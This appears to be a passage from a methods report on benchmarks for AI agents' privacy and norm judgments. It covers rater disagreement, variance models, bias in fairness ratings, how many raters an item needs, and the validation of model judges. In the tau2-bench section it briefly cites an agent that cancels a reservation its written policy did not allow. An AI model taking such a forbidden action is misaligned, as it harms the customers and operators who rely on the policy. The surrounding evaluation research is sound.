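### What raters infer from an added fact

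A designer can remove almost any split between raters by adding a strong enough fact. If the colleague had begged the assistant to tell the manager, nearly everyone would accept the message, but this would reveal little about the original case. Designers can help guard against this by writing two versions of the case for each assumption, one where it is true and one where it is false, and by using only facts that commonly vary in real offices.

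Raters also infer missing facts from the ones they read. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Stating the country's trade links and alliances reduced such differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on religion, region or oil reserves. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract did not reduce the differences.

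Raters who read that the colleague agreed may likewise infer that the colleague and the manager get on well. The 19-to-1 verdict is still a sound label for that version, but it doesn't prove that consent alone changed people's minds. Researchers could add facts to rule out every such inference, but Dafoe and colleagues warn that very detailed descriptions can exhaust respondents or become implausible. Auspurg and Düval recommend pilot studies to find the right amount of detail.

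### When the agent doesn't have the facts

An office assistant that finds the word "surgery" in a colleague's calendar may be unable to tell whether the colleague agreed to share it. Such gaps are common. *ContextLens* (2026) used language models to check privacy and safety cases against European law, and found that nearly all the cases left more than five relevant factors unknown. In one test, wrong verdicts were 29 per cent more likely than correct ones to involve incomplete context. A benchmark with only fully described cases would test whether an agent knows the norms, but not whether it acts sensibly when it lacks the facts.

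Designers can test this view by stating in the case that the assistant has no record of whether the colleague agreed. Raters then can't assume consent, and have to judge what the assistant should do when it doesn't know. They would probably agree more than they did about the original case, because the assistant can give only the return date or ask the user.

Some disagreements don't depend on missing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that many moral disputes rest on beliefs about non-moral facts, such as the effects of the death penalty, but it calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even when nobody lacked evidence or reasoned badly. One proposed example comes from Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi in the 1950s and concluded that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that non-moral beliefs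 could not explain. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) criticises the idea that ignorance of non-moral facts accounts for many false moral beliefs.

Critics have challenged the proposed examples of radical disagreement. The encyclopedia entry suggests that it may be too early to estimate confidently how common such disagreement is, because philosophers haven't settled what counts as a shortcoming in someone's reasoning. Benchmark designers face a similar uncertainty if the last version of the surgery case still splits the raters 10 to 10. The raters may have different standards, or they may be making different assumptions about a fact that the designer hasn't noticed is missing. Publishing the facts already tried, with the ratings for each version, would let other researchers look for any that are still missing.

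## Which disagreements are errors, and which deserve to be kept

Neither the majority label nor the soft label for the surgery case shows why eight raters accepted the disclosure. A designer could learn a lot by asking the raters to judge the case again, because people are more likely to change an answer that was a slip than one they believe. But a consistent, sincere answer can still be prejudiced, so designers also have to decide which answers should count.

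### Four sources of variation

Suppose several raters each rate several items more than once. We can write the rating that rater i gives item j on occasion t as:

yᵢⱼₜ = m + cⱼ + rᵢ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

Here m is the average of all the ratings, and cⱼ is how far the item's own average lies above or below it. The rater's general leaning, rᵢ, is how lenient or strict they are across all items. The rater-by-item interaction, dᵢⱼ, is how far their view of this item departs from what their leaning would predict. The error, eᵢⱼₜ, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

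Var(y) = Var(c) + Var(r) + Var(d) + Var(e)

Researchers also use this kind of model to predict whether a rater gives the wrong label, in which case c measures how difficult the item is.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who disagree about how much consent matters, each rate two disclosures to a manager twice. Their ratings average to the ones they gave earlier.

| What the assistant tells the manager | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
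|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, without consent | −20 | −40 | −40 | −20 |
| Surgery, with consent | 40 | 20 | −20 | −40 |

The eight ratings average −15. Ana's four average 0 and Ben's average −30, so each person is 15 points from the overall average, which gives a variance of 15², or 225. The other parts work out in the same way:

| Source | Typical departure | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
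| Item | 15 points | 225 | 29% |
| Rater's general leaning | 15 points | 225 | 29% |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 15 points | 225 | 29% |
| Error | 10 points | 100 | 13% |

The item's share of the variance doesn't make people disagree about the same case. Of the remaining 550, error accounts for only 100, so most of the disagreement between Ana and Ben is stable. If they had rated each disclosure only once, we could not have separated the interaction from the error. With real data, researchers estimate the variances with a multilevel model, because averages of a few ratings still contain error, which makes people look more different than they are.

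The shares also depend on which items the researcher chooses. If the researcher had included only disclosures made with consent, Ana would have rated each one 60 points higher than Ben, and their disagreement about consent would have looked like a general difference in leniency.

### Asking the same raters twice

Suppose the twenty raters of the surgery case judge it again a month later and again split 12 to 8. The table shows two ways this could happen.

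| First answer, then second | Mostly convictions | Mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate, inappropriate | 11 | 7 |
| Inappropriate, appropriate | 1 | 5 |
| Appropriate, inappropriate | 1 | 5 |
| Appropriate, appropriate | 7 | 3 |
| Same answer both times | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Kappa between the rounds | .79 | −.04 |

The soft label is .60 in both columns, but it describes people with different views only in the first. In the second, a person's first answer doesn't help predict their next one.

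Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, ran a survey of this kind twice, four months apart. Raters read conversations with a chatbot and answered 24 questions about the safety of its last reply and one about whether the conversation made sense. Nineteen raters took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

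These counts are hard to interpret without rates. Someone who judged all 990 conversations in both rounds would have answered 24,750 questions twice, so ten contradictions would be negligible and 3,199 would be 13 per cent. If the person had judged fewer conversations, 3,199 would be a higher share. Aroyo and colleagues also don't say whether the contradictions fell mainly on the conversations that divided the raters. A benchmark designer would need to know this, because people can easily be consistent about replies that nobody finds unsafe.

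Raters who change their answer after four months may have changed their minds rather than made a mistake. A repeated answer doesn't always reflect a considered judgment, because a rater may misread the scenario the same way twice, for example by thinking the manager is the one having surgery, or may remember their first answer and repeat it. Designers can catch some of these cases by asking for a brief explanation each time.

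### Four raters judge their own labels

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes a statistical framework for separating these sources of variation and tests it on VariErr NLI, the text-implication data from LeWiDi-2025. Two months after labelling the items, the four raters reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. The paper fits three models, each with a different outcome. The table shows how much each source varied, on the log-odds scale.

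| What the model predicts | Items | Person who labelled | Person who reviewed | Pairing of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a label departs from the consensus | .55 | .09 | – | – |
| Whether people reject their own label | .00 | 1.41 | – | – |
| Whether a reviewer accepts a label | .94 | .02 | 1.16 | .23 |

Differences between items matter most when consensus defines the right answer. When people's own later judgments define it, almost all the measured variation is between raters. In the third model, reviewers' strictness also varies somewhat more than items do. The paper concludes that stable differences between raters outweigh the ambiguity of items in this dataset, and that individual truths describe the data better than a single shared truth does.

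The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. With only four raters, one unusually self-critical person could produce much of the 1.41. That figure also measures how much people differ in their tendency to reject their own work, which could reflect carelessness in the first round as easily as distinct standards. The variation between pairings is better evidence of shared interpretations, because some people accept each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. But this variation is fairly small, and the 16 pairings include the four in which people reviewed themselves. The paper adds that two people may regularly agree because they share a poor shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both texts.

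A more useful result for benchmark designers is that raters were more likely to stand by their own labels on ambiguous items. Their odds of rejecting those labels were about a third lower than on other items, even though the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high. Some of that ninefold difference is built in, because the paper identified ambiguity from the raters' own answers. But if people disagreed on these items simply because they made mistakes, we would expect them to reject their own labels more often, not less.

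### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Expert raters can also disagree substantially, even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, such as empathy and correctness, which they had practised and discussed together for 90 minutes. Differences between the replies accounted for only 9 to 30 per cent of the variance in ratings, depending on the scale.

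The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of a language model. Expert A's ratings averaged 3.8 and Expert C's 2.1. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview, Expert C said a reply had to remind users that it came from an AI and not a professional to earn a high grade. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

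Nobody rated a reply twice, so the study can't separate interaction from error. But one round of ratings can still reveal an expert's general tendency to score high or low, because random errors would largely average out over 360 replies. The 1.7-point gap is therefore good evidence that the experts applied different standards on this scale. Krippendorff's alpha was −.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one expert scoring high when others scored low. But a consistent gap can by itself produce a negative alpha, even if the experts rank the replies in a similar order.

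If a designer only wants to know which replies are better, they can subtract each expert's average score from that expert's scores and compare the results. This doesn't show whether a reply is acceptable, because that depends on the standard the experts disagree about. It would be better to ask the experts separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it should have to. They would probably agree on the first question, and the benchmark could record their disagreement on the second.

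Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to coherent clinical philosophies and doubt that more discussion would resolve it. Their evidence is strongest on boundaries. They also argue that Expert C consistently saw the replies as more harmful, but the paper describes the harm scales inconsistently, first saying that 5 is the best score and later that high scores mean more harm. Missing facts may also have contributed to the disagreement. Expert B said raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

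### A prejudice that men and women shared

None of these methods can show that a stable judgment is a good one. In 1997, Jasso and Murray Webster published a study of double standards using ratings collected in 1974 from 200 white adults in Baltimore, who judged whether the earnings of fictitious workers were fair. According to *Gender Bias in Justice Evaluations of Earnings* (Sauer, 2020), both men and women considered higher earnings just for men than for women.

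According to *Why Should Women Get Less?* (Auspurg, Hinz and Sauer, 2017), the gap arose because respondents thought men deserved both a higher basic wage and more for each increase in education. In terms of the equations Jasso fits to respondents, both the baseline and the weight on schooling depended on the worker's sex. To use invented figures, if respondents allowed men $6,000 plus $500 per year of schooling, and women $5,000 plus $400, the fair wage after 12 years would be $12,000 for men and $9,800 for women.

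Auspurg and colleagues found a smaller gap in Germany in 2009, where 1,604 people rated the fairness of 26,207 described salaries from −5 (unfairly low) to +5 (unfairly high). For the same salary and qualifications, ratings were .233 points higher if the employee was a woman. Ratings rose by 2.873 points for each unit of log earnings, so the fair wage for a woman, as a share of a man's, was:

exp(−.233 / 2.873) = .92

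Yet when the researchers asked directly, 94.5 per cent of respondents said that an employee's gender should not matter at all. Male and female respondents showed much the same bias. Extra facts did not remove it. The ratio was .92 when descriptions had five features, .94 with eight and .91 with twelve, even though the longest descriptions included job performance. Extra facts had made more difference in the housework vignettes, but the salary descriptions never mentioned a partner, so some respondents may have assumed that men were supporting a family.

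The bias isn't universal. *Do opinions on fair salaries vary with gender in South Africa?* reports two experiments that found none. Sauer found none among 1,734 German social science students either, but did find it in two samples of the general population. The bias was larger in German states where men earned much more than women. People's sense of what is fair therefore seems to depend partly on the inequalities around them, and labels based on their answers may reproduce those inequalities.

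A designer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this bias, because men and women agreed. The researchers found it by varying the employee's gender independently of everything else. A benchmark can do the same with matched pairs, which are two items that are identical except for one feature. In the surgery case, one version could describe a man's surgery and the other a woman's. If raters say that gender shouldn't matter but accept the disclosure only when the colleague is a woman, their answers conflict with their own principle. The designer then has a reason to give both versions the same label, though someone still has to decide which label.

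### Testing a norm against its purposes

Raters may disagree about whether a feature matters, so designers need a way to judge the norms themselves. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, does not treat established norms as correct merely because people expect others to follow them, since some became established only because of the limits of older technology. When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, she compares the two in three stages.

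She begins with the interests of the people affected, including benefits, costs, risks and shifts in power. She then considers general moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom from discrimination. Finally, she asks how well each practice serves the purposes and values of its context. Ballot secrecy, for example, protects individual voters from intimidation and serves democracy by letting people vote as they prefer.

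In the surgery case, the manager benefits from knowing when to arrange cover, but the colleague may lose out if the manager becomes reluctant to give them demanding work. The manager also has power over the colleague's pay and promotion, so unfair treatment is a serious risk. The purposes of the workplace include getting the work done and letting staff take medical leave without fear. An assistant that gives only the return date would mostly serve both purposes. This supports the label "inappropriate", unless the manager needs the reason to plan, for instance because the colleague will need different duties afterwards.

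Raters who apply the test can still disagree, because they may weigh these purposes differently and Nissenbaum gives no formula for combining the three stages. But they can use it to separate reasons that deserve consideration from those that don't. The need to cover shifts deserves consideration as a reason to accept the disclosure because it relates to a real purpose of the workplace, while the entertainment value of gossip about colleagues does not.

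### When disagreement is worth having

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers often lose useful knowledge by suppressing disagreement. They describe four ways that differences between people can improve a group's judgments, each under certain conditions. They don't think every minority opinion is worth preserving.

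People with different backgrounds may bring different knowledge and approaches to a problem. This variety helps most when a task is complex or uncertain, and may make little difference in routine work. A mixed group of raters would probably add little to a judgment about whether an assistant may send someone their own calendar, but could add a lot in the surgery case.

Members of marginalised groups may also notice harms that others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people gain this understanding by reflecting on and resisting oppression together, not automatically by belonging to a group. Recruiting a few raters from a group therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark includes what the group knows. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations. For disclosures about health, this might mean consulting a disability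 group as well as recruiting people who have taken medical leave.

Disagreement can make people give reasons and look for evidence, but only if they learn that others disagree. Raters who work alone and submit only a label don't get this benefit. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe the only evaluator to spot a privacy risk, which she sees because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with a system's output. Majority voting would treat her answer as an outlier, but if she could explain it, the others might change theirs.

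Finally, if informed people disagree about a case, a designer should be less sure of its label, even if the disagreement doesn't change it.

These arguments are about knowledge, and Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately leave political reasons aside. The absent colleague arguably deserves a say because the information is about them, even if they know nothing that the raters don't. An argument that disagreement improves judgments can't justify including them on that ground.

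### Grounds for discarding a minority answer

The clearest reason to discard an answer is that the rater misread the case and withdraws the answer once someone points this out. An explanation that contradicts the text is nearly as strong a reason, for example if a rater writes that the manager should be allowed to keep their own surgery private when the surgery was someone else's. Disagreement with the designer's interpretation isn't enough, because the text may support both readings.

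If a rater often changes their answers to clear items, that is good evidence that they are unreliable, and it may justify removing all their ratings. A single change on a contested item is much weaker evidence, since the rater may be torn. In that case, the designer could count each answer as half a vote, or ask the rater how sure they are. Any repeat test should include clear items, to show how often careful people contradict themselves when they have little reason to be torn.

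An answer is also suspect if it depends on a feature that the rater agrees is irrelevant, as with the man's and woman's surgery. This is easiest to show when the same person has judged both versions, preferably some time apart. If different people judge each version, the comparison can show that the group is biased but not which raters are.

Discarding an answer because the reason behind it is bad is harder to justify. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that poor evidence or fallacious reasoning can lower the weight of a judgment, which is more cautious than deleting it. A designer who excludes an answer as prejudiced should say which interest or value it disregards, and should publish the score with and without that answer. Readers who disagree with the exclusion can then see how much it changed the score.

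An answer shouldn't be discarded because it is in the minority or because the rater has often disagreed with others. This rules out relying on the Dawid-Skene model or Aroyo and Welty's filter to decide which answers to drop.

A designer should apply the same tests to the majority as to the minority. Suppose that two of the eight raters who accepted the surgery disclosure misread it, and another accepts it only for women. If the designer excludes these three and checks nobody else, 12 of the remaining 17 raters object, or 71 per cent, and the majority looks stronger than before. But if three of the twelve objectors also misread the case, the correct figure is 9 of 14, or 64 per cent.

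## How many raters a contested case needs, and whether rankings survive

Even if every answer in the surgery case is valid, the split describes only twenty people. Suppose they come from a large population in which 60 per cent would object to the disclosure. If a researcher draws three raters at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that most of them will accept it, and the benchmark will then record the opposite of what most people think. With five raters the chance is 32 per cent, and with 25 it is still 15 per cent.

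| Raters | Wrong majority if 95% object | If 80% object | If 60% object | Standard error of a .60 soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 10% | 35% | .28 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6% | 32% | .22 |
| 25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 15% | .10 |
| 101 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | .05 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the share of raters who object and the share of the population who would. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the population share and n is the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters. If 12 of 20 raters object, that is compatible with 39 to 78 per cent of the population objecting, so we can't be confident that most people would object. Getting within 10 percentage points of the true share 95 per cent of the time takes about 92 raters, and getting within 5 points takes about 370.

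Benchmarks commonly use three to five raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, point out that this number comes from research on machine learning generally, not on evaluation. Small panels work well when nearly everyone agrees, but on contested items they make good and bad agents hard to tell apart. Suppose two agents do equally well on 80 clear items. On another 20 items like the surgery case, one always sides with the population's majority and the other never does. Labels from the whole population would put them 20 points apart. With three raters per item, the expected gap is about 6 points, and the worse agent ties or wins about one time in eight. With 25 raters, the expected gap is about 14 points.

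A designer can avoid this shrinkage by scoring the agent against each rater separately and averaging the scores. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends this when the value of a judgment depends on the person, but finds no justified best practice when an objective answer exists but nobody has recorded it. With this method, the first agent would score .6 on average on each contested item and the second .4. The expected gap is 4 points whether the panel has three people or 25, though a smaller panel gives a noisier result.

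### One rating each, or 25

A designer who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items or ten for each of 100. Suppose raters judge two systems' messages directly, and the designer wants the average difference in quality. The variance of that average is:

σ²ᵢₜₑₘ/N + σ²ᵣₐₜᵢₙ₉/(NK)

Here N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item. The term σ²ᵢₜₑₘ is the variance across items of the true difference between the systems, and σ²ᵣₐₜᵢₙ₉ is the variance of the error in a single rating of that difference. If both standard deviations are 20 points, 1,000 items rated once give a standard error of 0.9 points, while 100 items rated ten times give 2.1. Adding items averages out both kinds of variation, but adding ratings to existing items reduces only the rating error.

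Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three translators per document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a second study put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English-German compared with assigning translations freely.

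The calculation changes when a benchmark compares a system's predictions with the panel's soft label. Absolute error, like the Manhattan distance described earlier, can then favour a wrong prediction if panels are small. With three raters, a model that predicts that 70 per cent of people would object to the surgery disclosure has a slightly lower average error (.2296) than one that correctly predicts 60 per cent (.2304), and adding more items of this kind would make the wrong model more likely to rank first. With 25 raters, the correct model does clearly better, with an average error of .077 compared with .115.

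Squared error doesn't have this problem. Its expected value is p(1 − p)/K + (q − p)², where q is the model's prediction. The first term doesn't depend on the model, so the expected difference between the two models is .01 for any panel size. A designer with small panels and many items should therefore prefer squared error to absolute error.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to study the trade-off. The researchers fitted statistical models to real ratings, including judgments of toxic and offensive posts. They then generated answers from a human panel, an artificial system whose answers followed the same distribution as the panel's, and a second system whose answers followed a slightly distorted version of it. Finally, they checked how much data it took to tell the two systems apart at the usual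 5 per cent significance threshold.

With 1,000 items, comparing systems by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all. When the comparison instead counted the items on which each system came closer to the panel, adding items helped more than adding raters. Small changes in the scores often don't change which system wins an item. If one system's error is .10 and the other's is .12, the first still wins if a new panel changes its error to .11. Mean absolute error reflects every such change, so it benefits more from the steadier averages of larger panels.

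The advice from translation differs partly because Riley and colleagues were ranking systems by average quality, not testing how well the systems matched a distribution of opinion. Their raters were also trained experts. Riley and colleagues compared only one rating per item with two, so we can't infer the effect of 25 ratings per item from their results. They also caution that other kinds of evaluation may have different patterns of noise.

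The simulations may also overstate how useful extra raters are in practice. The worse system in Homan and colleagues' simulation is a distorted copy of the better one, so a modest set of items can reveal the difference. Real agents have weaknesses in particular areas, so one might handle medical facts well but mishandle job applications, and a designer would need many items to find that out.

*Forest vs Tree* extended the simulations to answers in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", using five datasets. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough under at least one scoring method, almost always with more than ten raters per item. This total isn't directly comparable with the 25,000, because the number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the two systems are, and the researchers included much larger distortions. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better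 AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority vote, and adding raters to capture the range of opinion.

### Following each rater across items

These simulations treat the ratings of different items as independent, but most raters judge many items. Someone who is strict about disclosures will be strict about all of them, and adding items doesn't cancel that out. If the same K raters judge all N items once, the average of all their ratings has a variance of:

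Var(c)/N + Var(r)/K + [Var(d) + Var(e)]/(NK)

As before, c stands for differences between items, r for raters' general leanings, d for rater-by-item interactions and e for error. Only adding raters can reduce the second term. In the example of Ana and Ben, raters' leanings had a standard deviation of 15 points. Five such raters would leave an uncertainty of 6.7 points in the average even if they judged a million disclosures, while 100 raters would reduce it to 1.5 points.

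Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings. In their subset of the DICES chatbot-safety data, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could either sample whole raters, keeping each person's answers together, or sample answers separately for each conversation, ignoring who gave them. For the toxic comments used in jury learning, they kept together batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated.

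The table shows the smallest budget that distinguished the two simulated systems and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. The worse system had 30 per cent of its answers randomly altered.

| Data | Raters followed across items? | Absolute error: ratings needed | Raters per item | Majority-vote accuracy: ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
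| DICES | No | 1,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Yes | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Toxic comments | No | 500 | 9 | 500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Yes | 1,000 | 20 | 2,500 | 1 |

Under absolute error, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. These figures are rough, because above ten raters the researchers tested only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The best number for DICES might be higher than 100, the largest number tested. With 20 per cent of answers altered, the increases were smaller, from 80 to 100 for DICES and from 8 to 10 for toxic comments.

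The firmer result is that ignoring who gave each answer makes a benchmark look more reliable than it is. With 20 per cent of answers altered, 25,000 DICES ratings seemed enough to separate the systems by majority-vote accuracy when the researchers ignored which rater gave each answer, but even 50,000 were not enough when they took this into account.

A budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations if each needs 100 raters. Ten conversations can be enough to detect a system whose errors are spread at random, but ten office scenarios could hardly represent the range of what an assistant might disclose. A benchmark designer should treat the figure of 100 raters as evidence that small panels are risky, not as a target for every item.

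### When the treatment of disagreement changes the winner

For someone choosing between systems, better labels matter most if they change which system ranks first. Suppose two agents take a benchmark with 80 items on which all raters agree and 20 on which raters split 60 to 40. Agent A gets 78 of the clear items right and matches the majority on 8 of the contested ones. Agent B gets 72 of the clear items right and matches the majority on 17 of the contested ones.

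| Treatment of contested items | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the majority label | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Average over individual raters | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Leave them out | 97.5% | 90.0% |

B wins under majority labels and A wins under the other two treatments. Under majority labels, A leads by 6 points on the clear items and B leads by 9 on the contested ones. Averaging over raters reduces B's lead on the contested items to 1.8 points, because agreeing with 60 per cent of people instead of 40 per cent gains only 0.2 points per item. If one agent had led on both kinds of item, it would have won under all three treatments.

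*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* reports that the ranking of two training methods reverses depending on the measure used. It compares language models trained on majority labels with the same models trained on the full distribution of 100 people's answers about whether one sentence follows from another. The two groups chose the majority answer about equally often (77 and 78 per cent). Training on majority labels gave a lower average error when models' confidence was compared with the majority labels (.036 against .098). Training on distributions gave a lower error when their predictions were compared with the distribution of people's answers (.031 against .090).

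Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, tested whether a different way of combining ratings makes rankings less dependent on who the raters are. Their method starts with the Dawid-Skene model but keeps its probabilities instead of rounding them to one label. A response earns:

credit(i) = Σ꜀ γᵢ꜀v(c)

Here γᵢ꜀ is the estimated probability that response i has quality level c, and v(c) is the credit for that level. For example, a response with an 80 per cent chance of being correct and a 20 per cent chance of being wrong earns .8. A system's score is the average credit of its responses. Small changes in the panel then change the score gradually, whereas under majority vote losing one rater can flip a label.

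The researchers compared this method with majority vote and the ordinary Dawid-Skene model on four sets of human ratings. They repeatedly removed some raters and measured how many places each system's rank shifted.

| Dataset | Ratings per response | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Expected credit | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (general questions) | 7.0 | .259 | .223 | .197 | 0 of 6 |
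| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2.0 | .503 | .503 | .587 | 5 of 6 |

The last column compares the rankings from majority vote and expected credit, using all the raters. On MT-Bench, where people agreed only 53 per cent of the time, expected credit made ranks somewhat steadier. All six models kept their places, even though one model's score rose from .478 to .622. The ranking changed only on MSLR, where a different system took first place and expected credit was less stable than majority vote. That dataset has two raters and 39 responses, or between four and eight per system, so it can't support a reliable ranking under any method.

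Expected credit also inherits the Dawid-Skene model's false certainty about contested items. An agent that objected to the surgery disclosure could get nearly full credit, as it would under majority vote. The method can make a ranking more stable, but it doesn't record that eight people disagreed.

### Disputed labels on tau2-bench

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) examined what happens when researchers drop disputed labels. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers while following a written policy. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation when the policy didn't allow it. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations on three questions, then settled their disagreements in a meeting.

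Im used the labels to rank four automatic methods of scoring agents, not the agents themselves. The methods were the benchmark's own check of the final database, a simple rule about whether the agent should have changed any records, and two versions of a model judge. Im then repeated the comparison without the 80 of 360 labels that the two people had initially disagreed about.

| Question | Kappa | Labels dropped | Scoring methods' agreement with people | Order after dropping labels |
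|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | .686 | 19 of 120 | .584 to .818 | Unchanged |
| Did it change records only when it should? | .477 | 30 of 120 | .575 to .758 | Unchanged |
| Did it comply with the policy? | .306 | 31 of 120 | .595 to .672 | Changed |

The order of the four methods changed only on policy compliance, probably because they were too close together on that question. The number of disputed labels can't explain the change, because the question about records lost almost as many and kept its order. On policy compliance, none of the differences between the methods was significant, and all four did worse than a rule that always answered "compliant", which would have agreed with people 68.8 per cent of the time. Im therefore declines to rank them on that question.

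The low kappa for policy compliance is a warning for norm-conformity benchmarks. Even with a written policy, two people disagreed about a quarter of the conversations after they had met to agree on a narrower definition and judged this question again. Both worked for the same company, and one was Im, so people with less in common might disagree more.

### Spending 3,000 ratings

Suppose a designer can afford 3,000 ratings and expects raters to split on a fifth of the items as in the surgery case. With three ratings on each of 1,000 items, the raters' majority would disagree with the population's on about 70 of the 200 contested items. With 25 ratings on each of 120 items, it would disagree on only about 4 of the 24 contested items, but the benchmark would cover far fewer situations.

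A compromise is to collect five ratings on each of 200 items, then use the remaining 2,000 ratings on items where the first five raters disagree. If 95 per cent of people agree on each clear item, about 73 items would show a split, and each could get 27 new raters. Roughly half of those 73 would be contested. The first round would miss about 4 of the 40 contested items because all five raters would happen to agree on them. The designer should calculate the soft labels for the 73 items from the new ratings alone, because selecting items for disagreement in the first round makes the first ratings look more divided than the population is.

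Recruiting 150 people to judge 20 items each would also be better than recruiting 15 people to judge 200 each, because a few unusually strict or lenient raters would have less influence. If people rate agents' messages directly, the same person should judge every agent's message for a given item, as Riley and colleagues recommend.

With this budget, the designer can reasonably claim that one agent fits the raters' judgments better than another if its lead is larger than the sampling error from both raters and items, and remains under different treatments of the contested items. The designer doesn't need the correct majority label for every item to make this claim. *AltRA-Test* (2026), for example, recommends at least 100 items, with panels of only three annotators, for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators.

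Claims about individual items need more data. Even with 27 raters, a soft label of .60 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The designer can say that people are divided about the surgery disclosure, but not precisely how divided they are. If the raters were split equally between managers and non-managers, reporting each group's share separately would widen the margin to about 26 points for each group.

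Adding raters from the same source can't correct for the people that source leaves out. Homan and colleagues point out that significance tests estimate the error from random sampling, not the bias from an unrepresentative sample.

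## Whether model judges can stand in for people who disagree

An agent writes new messages in every test, and human ratings of its old messages don't show how people would judge the new ones. Hiring a new panel for each test would be slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use a model judge, a language model that rates another system's output in place of people.

Researchers usually check a model judge by collecting several human ratings for each item in a sample, combining them into a majority label and counting how often the judge matches it. In a sample with 80 clear items and 20 contested ones, a judge could score 80 per cent without matching the label on any contested item.

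### Forced choice and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the problem to how surveys question raters. Most surveys use forced choice, which makes a rater pick one answer even if several seem reasonable. A survey could instead ask for a response set, meaning all the answers the rater finds reasonable. In the surgery case, this set could be "inappropriate", "appropriate", or both.

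The same 12 to 8 split can come from very different groups of people. The table assumes that raters who find both answers reasonable pick each half the time.

| Answers that raters find reasonable | Firmly divided | Partly torn | Mostly torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "inappropriate" | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Only "appropriate" | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Forced choice | 12 to 8 | 12 to 8 | 12 to 8 |
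| Find "appropriate" reasonable | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Guerdan and colleagues describe how a rater's view becomes a recorded answer:

1. The rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers they would consistently endorse if they read the item carefully.
2. Carelessness can add or remove an answer, which gives the observed response set.
3. Under forced choice, the rater picks one answer from the observed set.

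In symbols, O = F(Eθ\*), where θ\* is the share of raters with each stable response set and O is the share who give each answer. E contains the chances that carelessness turns one response set into another, and F contains the chances that a rater with a given set picks each answer. Suppose two of the six torn raters in the "partly torn" group overlook the case for "appropriate". Eleven raters now see only "inappropriate" as reasonable, five see only "appropriate", and four see both. If those four divide evenly, the recorded answers are 13 "inappropriate" and 7 "appropriate".

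Even if every rater is careful, researchers can't infer response sets from forced-choice answers when there are more possible sets than answers. They can fix this by adding a third answer, "both are reasonable", and telling raters to choose it whenever it applies.

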